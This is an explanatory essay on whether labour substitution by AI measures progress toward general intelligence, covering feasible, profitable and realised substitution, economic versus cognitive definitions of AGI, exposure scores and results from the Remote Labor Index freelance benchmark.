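# Labour substitution as a measure of progress toward general intelligence

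## What AI can do, what it is used for, and what the economy shows

Labour substitution is the replacement of human work by machines. Some people use it to judge how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means the ability to do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can do, though researchers dispute the exact definition. People do many of those tasks for pay, so it seems natural to look at how much paid work AI takes over, how widely people use it and how much it raises output. Others argue that these figures measure markets, institutions and prices, and are weak evidence of what a system can do.

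By late 2026 AI's technical achievements had far outpaced its measured effect on the economy. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and two independent groups confirmed the result the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reported that mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, though Anthropic did not define a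 "contribution".

Yet US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). The economist Luis Garicano pointed out in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that even a rate of 4.1 percent was lower than any between February 1970 and September 1999. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

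The proofs may be a sign that AI is close to superintelligence. Alternatively, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggested, the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. The calm labour market does not by itself favour either interpretation, because many things besides capability determine how much a gain in capability affects society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describe "a long causal chain" between the gain and its effect.

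### Tasks, jobs and automation

A task is one unit of work, such as reading a scan. A job is a set of tasks linked by responsibility and context. Radiologists read scans, but they also check the findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, explain the result and sign the report.

The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because a forecast about tasks can be roughly right while the forecast about jobs fails. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes a persistent shortage of radiologists, in a field where US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. An ageing population partly explains the shortage. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set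 of slides for a World Bank audience, remarks that nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists still outperform AI, and asks whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks.

AI automates a task when it does the task without a person, and augments it when it helps a person do it. The economists Althoff and Reichardt (2026) add simplification, where AI lowers the skill a task requires so that a less trained person can do it. Published figures often combine these effects. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with the consultancy Accenture, estimated that AI can automate or augment 41 percent of all work tasks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*. That figure does not show how many of the tasks would still need a person.

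Substitution needs similar care, because the word covers three quantities:

- Feasible substitution is the work that AI could do to an acceptable standard if people allowed it and set it up to.
- Profitable substitution is the part of that work which AI would also do for less than it costs to pay a person.
- Realised substitution is the work that people used to do and that AI now does in practice.

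### The chain from capability to economic effect

Narayanan divides the chain from AI capability to economic effects into four stages: methods (measured by benchmarks), products (by experiments on how much a tool helps its users), early adoption (by surveys) and adaptation (by economic indicators). If adaptation is split into smaller steps, the sequence is capability, product, adoption, changed workflow, productivity, and finally jobs, wages and output.

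Capability is what a system can do when it has the task and the means, whether or not anyone uses it that way. To turn a capability into a product, a developer has to make the system reliable and put the capability where people will find it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. AI as Normal Technology reports that use rose steeply once GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically, though the ability had already been available.

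Whether people then adopt the product depends on price, law and trust. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis can still be sued for malpractice, however accurate the system is. Firms must also pay to fit AI into their existing organisation. The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this expense makes firms more likely to invest where they can automate a whole job, which favours automating jobs made up of few tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an analysis mostly finished in June, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

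A firm that buys AI software still has to change how it works, and habit and self-interest can get in the way. Three economists at Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US firms, from dental practices to investment funds, and Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) summarises what they heard. Building a good system requires the knowledge of experts, who have little wish to build their own replacement; one interviewee compared it to digging one's own grave. The firms that seemed to do best had redesigned the work, for example by including programmers in product planning and customer meetings. All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers and the sample was not random, so the interviews illustrate how adoption can fail but not how often it does. Fuller estimates that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, and suspects that bad data and untrained staff are to blame.

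A changed workflow raises productivity in proportion to how much work it affects. Narayanan's slides give an early estimate that generative AI was used in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of US work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is a quarter of the first, which corresponds to a 25 percent productivity gain in the affected hours. The estimate of hours is now out of date, but a large gain on a small share of hours is still a small gain overall. Even that gain assumes that workers spend the time saved on more work. One manager in the Anthropic interviews complained that employees spent the ten hours a week that AI had freed walking their dogs. And if another step, such as a regulator's approval, limits how fast the process can go, speeding up the rest adds little.

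Whether AI use reduces employment depends above all on demand. When a service gets cheaper and customers buy much more of it, a firm may need as many people as before. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* lists displacement, new tasks for people, demand, and the internal structure of the job among the factors that determine the outcome. National labour figures also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The US labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in the year to November 2026, and economists cite retirements and tighter immigration as possible causes, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

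### A translation agency

An invented example shows how much the three kinds of substitution can differ. An agency employs ten translators, who together work 1,600 hours a month at a cost of $40 an hour. It acquires software that can do 80 percent of its tasks, and for simplicity those tasks take up 80 percent of the hours, or 1,280. The remaining tasks include advising clients, translating literary texts and signing certified translations. All hours are net of time spent checking the software's output.

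Feasible substitution is therefore 80 percent, but the cost of reaching an acceptable standard varies with the text. For 720 of the hours, mostly product lists and internal documents, the software costs $5 per hour of work saved. Another 320 hours go into contracts and medical leaflets, where the agency would have to pay for a second system to check the first and for insurance against errors, at $50 per hour saved. The remaining 240 hours involve rare file formats and one-off clients, and setting up the software for them would cost $60 per hour saved. The software is cheaper than the translators, who cost $40 per hour, only for the 720 hours, so profitable substitution is 45 percent.

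In practice, the agency's contracts require a human translator for 240 of those 720 hours. Staff still do another 160 hours by hand because nobody has reorganised the work. That leaves 320 hours, so realised substitution is 20 percent.

| Kind of substitution | Hours a month | Share of the agency's work | Output per human hour if AI did that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 1,280 | 80% | 5 times the old level |
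| Profitable | 720 | 45% | 1.8 times |
| Realised | 320 | 20% | 1.25 times |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of the work that AI does. If orders stay constant, the agency now needs eight translators. If it cuts its prices and orders grow by 25 percent, with the same mix of texts, the work would take 2,000 hours without AI. People do 80 percent of it, or 1,600 hours, so the agency keeps all ten translators and its payroll is the same as before it had any software.

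The three numbers can also move separately. If the price of the second check falls from $50 to $30, profitable substitution rises to 65 percent. If the clients stop insisting on human translators, realised substitution rises to 35 percent. Neither change makes the software better at translating. The developer could also improve the software until it can do 95 percent of the work, while realised substitution stays at 20 percent.

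Translation shows that even the share of work AI could feasibly take over depends on the quality standard. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 articles in ten language pairs and found that its people changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publication. Between 5 and 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* reports that the association's founder, John Zimmerman, concluded that the articles needed human review, but told the BBC that unassisted AI is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. A medical translator quoted in the same article had seen an AI change "micro" to "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high.

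Measuring output in money can also mislead, because an industry's revenue can fall as the software that does its work improves. Tokyo Shōkō Research compared the accounts of 100 Japanese translation companies and found that their combined sales fell by 9.7 percent and their profits by 70.7 percent between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025. *AI’s Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan* reports the firm's explanation that machines now translate simple texts for free and that price competition has intensified.

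Economists have tried to estimate how much of the substitution that is feasible would also be profitable. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, argued that measures of exposure, which estimate the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, cannot predict the pace of automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. The firm stops when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves, and leaves the remaining work to people, even where full automation is technically possible. For 420 tasks that involve computer vision, the model implies that individual firms would profit from automating work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for those tasks. The share rises sharply if many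 firms use one system and split its fixed costs. Li and colleagues expect a figure considerably larger than 11 percent once language models are included.

### From the far end back to the near end

An outsider who saw only the agency's payroll would find ten translators before and ten after, and could not tell whether the software does 80 percent of the work or none. Someone who could observe realised substitution would learn more. If AI is doing 20 percent of the work acceptably, it can do at least that much, but the observation doesn't show how much more it could do. The general question is what one may conclude about AI's capability when an economic figure changes or stays the same.

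People already draw such conclusions, in opposite directions. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that AI has gained little traction in most jobs outside mathematics and coding. He adds that the total pay of programmers has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI made them much more productive. This is part of his case for doubting that excellence in a few fields brings general ability. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that economic effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so for them little change in the labour market is no evidence that capability has stalled.

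Forecasters have to decide whether 4 percent unemployment is a reason to move their dates for AGI later. Governments could go wrong by basing their plans on the latest jobs report. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He recommends preparing for much larger changes as a form of insurance. Investors want to know whether revenue will ever justify the spending on AI. Hanson says that AI companies' revenue has plateaued far below that level. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's filing, in which revenue for July to September 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024.

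Safety researchers have the least time to wait for national employment data. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said in an amended filing that it might imminently reach its own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. It also warned that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact. Those data come from inside the laboratory, well before any effect could appear in a national employment survey.

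## Defining general intelligence by the work it replaces

Some researchers and companies define general intelligence as the ability to do people's work. If it is instead defined as the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can do, the work AI takes over is at most evidence of it. Mark Gubrud was already using a work-based definition when he introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He had in mind systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, quotes Gubrud, reviews nine definitions and proposes its own.

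If AGI is defined as AI that has already replaced most work, payroll statistics measure it directly, and no laboratory could have AGI before the rest of the economy did. If the definition requires only that AI could replace most work, those statistics are evidence of AGI but not a direct measure of it.

### Five economic definitions

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the "employment test" in 2005. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than sending a robot to university to earn a degree. In lecture slides from 2008, Nilsson placed the employment test beside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The sample jobs on the slides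 include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program without a robot body would fail on part of the list however well it reasoned. Nilsson's wording concerns what machines can do, so the test measures whether substitution is feasible, regardless of its cost or whether any employer has replaced anyone.

OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" also describes an ability, so the natural reading is again feasible substitution, but to a higher standard. An AI bookkeeper whose work was acceptable but slightly worse than a human's, at a hundredth of the cost, would pass Nilsson's test and firms would buy it, but it would not count towards OpenAI's threshold. An AI that outperformed every human bookkeeper would count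 even if it cost $1,000 an hour and hardly any firm used it. The charter does not specify which humans the system has to outperform, or whether "most" refers to kinds of work, hours or wages.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. This "modern Turing test" is meant to detect "artificial capable intelligence", AI that can carry out complex projects in the open world. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on long, realistic tasks, but they consider the test narrower than OpenAI's definition and worry about the risks of a system that aims only at profit. Strictly, the test measures none of the three kinds of substitution, since the AI need not do anything an employee used to do. One realised profit is at best an unreliable sign of broad feasible ability. If a hundred systems with no business sense each staked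 their $100,000 on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake, about ten would pass.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial threshold for AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when it had. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI required systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit threshold supplemented a requirement much like the charter's, that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

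The word "ability" suggests that OpenAI need not have earned the money yet. The threshold comes closest to profitable substitution, but it concerns the seller's profit rather than the employer's saving. If three companies offered equally good systems, competition could push the price down to the cost of running them. Employers would then save large sums, but OpenAI might never be able to earn $100 billion from the same technology.

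The profit threshold no longer appears to apply. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone in *Our principles*, but did not define AGI.

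In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI within a model of the economy as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. For every kind of work, some finite amount of computation can do what a person would do. This is stricter than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most valuable work instead of all of it. Restrepo's definition requires only that substitution be feasible, so people may still do some work that machines could do, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. He also derives effects on growth and wages, but these are consequences of AGI in the model, not part of its definition.

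### The case for an economic definition

Many people care about AGI because of what it would do to work. Aguilera Briones (2026) compares families of AGI definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and considers this the strongest defence of the economic ones. A finance ministry that depends on income tax, for example, has little use for an AI's score on working memory but needs to know how much paid work AI can do.

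Work also provides an existing yardstick. Statistical agencies list occupations and record how many people work in them and what they earn, and employers have standards for acceptable work. Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition but credit it for offering a potential yardstick and for focusing on what a system achieves instead of how it works inside. Developers have less freedom to choose a test that favours their system when the test is the labour market than when it is a benchmark, although someone still has to decide which occupations to include.

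Perhaps the best argument for this definition is that whole jobs require skills that are hard to list. A receptionist has to notice that a visitor looks lost, remember what a manager asked for in March and judge whether a call is worth an interruption. An AI could pass a separate test of every skill its examiners had thought of and still fail as a receptionist because it lacked one they had missed.

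AI researchers themselves seem to treat "tasks" and "labour" as very different standards. Aguilera Briones cites survey results, from 2023, in which the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116. Both forecasts predate the advances of the past two years. The gap of 69 years is still telling, since jobs consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. Asking about whole jobs apparently brings to mind requirements that people overlook when they think about tasks. (The words "more cheaply" also make the survey's definition one of profitable substitution, unlike OpenAI's.)

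### Potential and deployment

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for a good definition of AGI, one of which is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". For example, they prefer a definition that requires a system to be capable of substituting for labour over one that requires it to have reached a certain level of substitution. A demonstration is enough to meet the first. A system could meet the second only after people had put it to work, so whether it counted as AGI would depend on laws, social attitudes and safety concerns.

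Levels of AGI, the framework by Morris and colleagues, grades a system by how well it performs and how many kinds of task it can do. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system at least matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with literate, fluent adults. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Emerging AGI. They think most earlier definitions of AGI correspond to the Competent level and OpenAI's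 to the Exceptional one.

Morris and colleagues also object that OpenAI's definition implies deployment, because a system has to be in use before anyone can realise its economic value. The charter's wording does not clearly imply this. A company could show that its system outperforms accountants by giving both the same set of accounts, without changing anyone's job. The objection is decisive against definitions that require a system to have already replaced workers, but Nilsson's test and Restrepo's model do not require deployment, and neither does OpenAI's charter on its most natural reading. Morris and colleagues' actual disagreement with Nilsson is over physical work, which they leave out of the requirements for AGI.

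### Value and cognition

Even a definition by feasible substitution makes intelligence depend on what people pay for. Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and works at enormous scale, without matching the worker's cognitive abilities. A system could also match people in areas where no labour market exists. Morris and colleagues note that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. These abilities might affect economic figures indirectly, through sales of novels or a chief executive's success, but it is unclear whether those figures would capture everything that counts as intelligence.

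*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures cognition directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10 percent. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists developed through more than a century of human testing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

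Hendrycks and colleagues aim to define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". No single person can do most economically valuable work. A well-educated adult cannot fill a tooth or land a plane without training, so a system could match that adult in all ten abilities and still fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. A system with an uneven profile across them might still do a great deal of paid work. They therefore warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

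A total of this kind can hide a gap that would matter in almost any job. With equal weights, a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to store anything new. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Google DeepMind published in March, reports a profile across ten faculties instead of a total. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

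Evaluators would give the AI a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The AI's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on even one faculty to struggle in some real situations. This is still only a plan, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

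Cognitive tests have their own weakness because they were designed for people. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that human tests presuppose features that all human test-takers share and an AI may lack. For example, a person who can recite a list after an hour can probably remember other things too, but a machine that can recite the list may not. The report adds that a new technology often transforms a process instead of taking over the worker's part in it. Even a perfect measurement of human-like ability might therefore reveal little about which workers AI will replace.

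François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, disagrees with both approaches because they measure how well a system performs. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Suppose one program learned bookkeeping from a million worked examples and another learned it from a manual in an afternoon. If they now keep books equally well, they can replace the same bookkeepers, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. With enough training data, a system can automate work without being efficient at acquiring skills.

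Scores on Chollet's puzzles have risen fast. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. Commercial models run outside the competition have since scored well above that, although the results are not directly comparable because the competition restricts computing power. The labour market has nonetheless stayed calm. This is consistent with a long diffusion lag, the delay between a capability's appearance and its widespread productive use, and also with the criticism that such puzzles mostly measure skill at that type of puzzle.

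Aguilera Briones scored each family of definitions on how well it could be used to settle publicly whether a given system is AGI. The criteria were whether the definition yields a test with an agreed outcome, requires breadth, clarifies the role of autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

| Family of definitions | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
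|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient skill acquisition (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

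The economic family of definitions outscores only the loosest alternative. OpenAI's charter loses marks because it compares AI with human workers without specifying the occupations, quality, supervision, cost or time allowed. One person both selected and rated the definitions, and nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that someone who needs an early warning of danger would weigh the criteria differently from someone making a public ruling, and should accept more false alarms.

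The paper also examines who applies a definition. Public reports indicate that, under the 2019 terms of the Microsoft partnership, OpenAI initially decided whether it had reached AGI. It had written the definition and had money at stake in the outcome. This conflict of interest came from the arrangement and would have been just as serious if the contract had used a cognitive definition.

### Four hard cases

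A feasibility reading judges AI by the work it could do if people allowed it, so a ban on a system does not change whether it counts as generally intelligent. Realised substitution has an absurd implication here. If a government banned a system that could do every job well, the system would replace no workers in that country, and by this standard it would have no general intelligence until the government repealed the ban.

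The drawback is that evaluators can no longer use the easiest evidence, employment statistics, and have to rely on trials. For some jobs a short trial shows little. It may take years to find out whether a head teacher has improved a school. Other jobs depend partly on legal authority. A notary's signature has legal force because the state grants notaries that authority, and no improvement in AI would give a machine's signature the same force. Evaluators have to judge how much of such a job is skill and how much is legal standing, which they would not have to do if they used employment statistics.

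Suppose that engineers build a thousand specialised machines, one for each occupation, which together do every job in the economy. All three kinds of substitution could reach 100 percent. Nilsson's fraction would be 1, and the collection would arguably count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural. Yet if a new occupation appeared, none of the machines could do it. The collection would hardly have satisfied Nilsson, who argued in the same 2005 article for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do a job. But his fraction alone does not distinguish such systems from the collection, and neither does a feasibility reading.

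Requiring a single system may not exclude the thousand machines. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating an AI together with its built-in tools and modules, partly because the human brain also has modules. The thousand machines could therefore count as one system if a program passed each request to the right machine. They would still lack the ability to learn, which is one of the ten faculties and part of generality in Levels of AGI. If the program could build a competent new machine for an unfamiliar job within a few weeks, it would be hard to deny that the whole system was general.

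The remedy is to require a system to learn jobs that nobody prepared it for, within stated limits of time and data. This brings the economic definition close to Chollet's, but makes it much harder to apply. New occupations appear slowly, and a developer may have trained its system on material about nearly all existing ones. Evaluators would have to invent jobs or find some that little has been written about.

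A definition of general intelligence that required only the replacement of most work, as it stood in 1800, would have counted farm machinery. Around 1800 most American workers farmed. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farming still employed 41 percent of the workforce in 1900, but under 2 percent a century later. Better seed and fertiliser contributed, but tractors, combine harvesters and other machines took over most of the labour, and nobody thinks these machines had general intelligence.

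OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy excludes a tractor with a driver. It would not exclude a fully driverless farm, even though such a farm could do nothing but farming. It also makes no difference whether a definition counts work that machines could do or only work they actually do, since farm machines meet both tests. They fall short of general intelligence because they do a narrow range of work. Farm work accounted for a vast number of hours but relatively few occupations, so farm machines score high if Nilsson's fraction counts hours and much lower if it counts each occupation once.

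Counting occupations is difficult too, because the result depends on how statisticians divide up work. If they replace "farm labourer" with separate entries for ploughing, reaping, threshing and milking, the number of occupations replaced by machines rises even though the machines have not changed. The variety of work that one system can take over is more informative about general intelligence than the amount, but statisticians keep much better records of the amount.

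The last difficulty is that automation changes which work is valuable. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, each worth $100 million a year, and AI learns to do six of them better than people. At the old prices, it does 60 percent of valuable work, which meets OpenAI's threshold of "most". Competition then cuts the price of those six by 95 percent, while the quantity of work stays the same. They are now worth $5 million each, or $30 million out of $430 million, so AI does only 7 percent of valuable work at current prices. It is now far below the threshold, though it has lost none of its ability. Nilsson's test has a similar problem if its list consists of jobs that people currently do, because each job leaves the list once machines take it over.

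A feasibility reading cannot solve this alone, because it still needs a list of work to apply to. The obvious solution is to fix the list at a certain date. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold from forecasting and risk research that does this. It is met by AI that could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it. A fixed list keeps its meaning, but developers can train AI specifically for the work on it. The list also becomes less relevant every year, because it omits the new jobs that people move into, which may be the ones AI does badly.

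An economic definition that covers all four cases would describe one system that can learn any job on a dated list, and some jobs not on it, at a stated cost, whether or not anyone deploys it. That is a reasonable definition of general intelligence, at least for paid work. No statistical office could measure it, and Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone can easily establish what AI could do without deploying it. The closest practical test is to give AI a sample of real paid work and compare its results with those of professionals. Burnell and colleagues recommend such evaluations alongside their own cognitive tests, because trials on real work are better suited to predicting economic effects.

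## Measuring what work AI could do

Researchers can estimate how much human labour AI could replace before employers adopt it. They can read descriptions of work and judge how much of it AI could do, or they can give AI the work and judge the result. Both methods follow Morris and colleagues' principle of assessing a system's potential rather than its deployment, but only the second measures what a system can do.

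### Exposure scores

Researchers who work from task descriptions usually start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks with hired professionals, counts 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Raters read each task description and apply a test, such as whether AI could halve the time the task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass the test. To get a national figure, researchers weight each occupation by its number of workers.

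The best-known figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on nine O*NET characteristics that make work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent accounted for 47 percent of US employment. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two, but did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take over. Many readers still took the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses.

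Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, whereas in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated individual tasks, using both people and GPT-4 as raters. They called a task exposed if a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it without reducing quality. About 15 percent of US workers' tasks were exposed with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent were exposed with software built on top of it.

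The wide gap between those figures comes from the rule for counting tasks that need extra software. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks. A language model alone would double the speed of 6, it would need extra software to do the same for 8 others, and AI would not help with the remaining 6. The occupation's exposure is 30 percent if the tasks that need software don't count, 50 percent if they count half, and 70 percent if they count fully.

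None of these figures forecasts job losses, because exposure scores leave out cost, adoption and demand. An occupation with 19 exposed tasks out of 20 may still need nearly as many people if the remaining task takes up most of the day. Economists use the scores to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations, which only requires the ranking to be roughly right.

A more basic flaw of exposure scores as evidence of progress towards AGI is that they rely on raters' opinions of what AI can do. A rater can judge that a model could halve the time it takes to prepare a tax return without testing whether it does. Higher scores the next year would mean that raters' opinions of AI had risen, perhaps for good reason, but they would not be new evidence of what AI can do.

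### Freelance projects

Trials on paid work do produce such evidence. The most realistic of the large ones is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some work from outside Upwork and ended up with 240 projects in 23 of the platform's 64 categories of work.

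The professionals reported that the projects took over 6,000 hours in total and were worth $143,991. The mean project took 28.9 hours and the median 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. In one public example, a freelancer spent 60 hours turning photographs of a set of earbuds into a 3D model and five animations. Another freelancer spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments.

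An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files, works alone and submits its own files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether the AI satisfied the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept the result. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement was likely because they rejected almost everything. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The study's judges spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project, though the researchers audited every deliverable that the judges accepted.

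In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, only 1.2 percent of the available money. GPT-5 had a pass rate of 1.7 percent. The judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or empty files in 18 percent. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had wanted 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisation.

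Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17 percent in early 2026, and in July the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that score was based on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent.

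By October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 51 of 240 projects (21.25 percent), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50 (20.83 percent) and Fable 5.1 with 43 (17.92 percent). The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the order of the three means little. The rise from 6 projects to 51 in a year is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the rise came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that each agent had a budget of $30. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would,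 and the first agent revised it.

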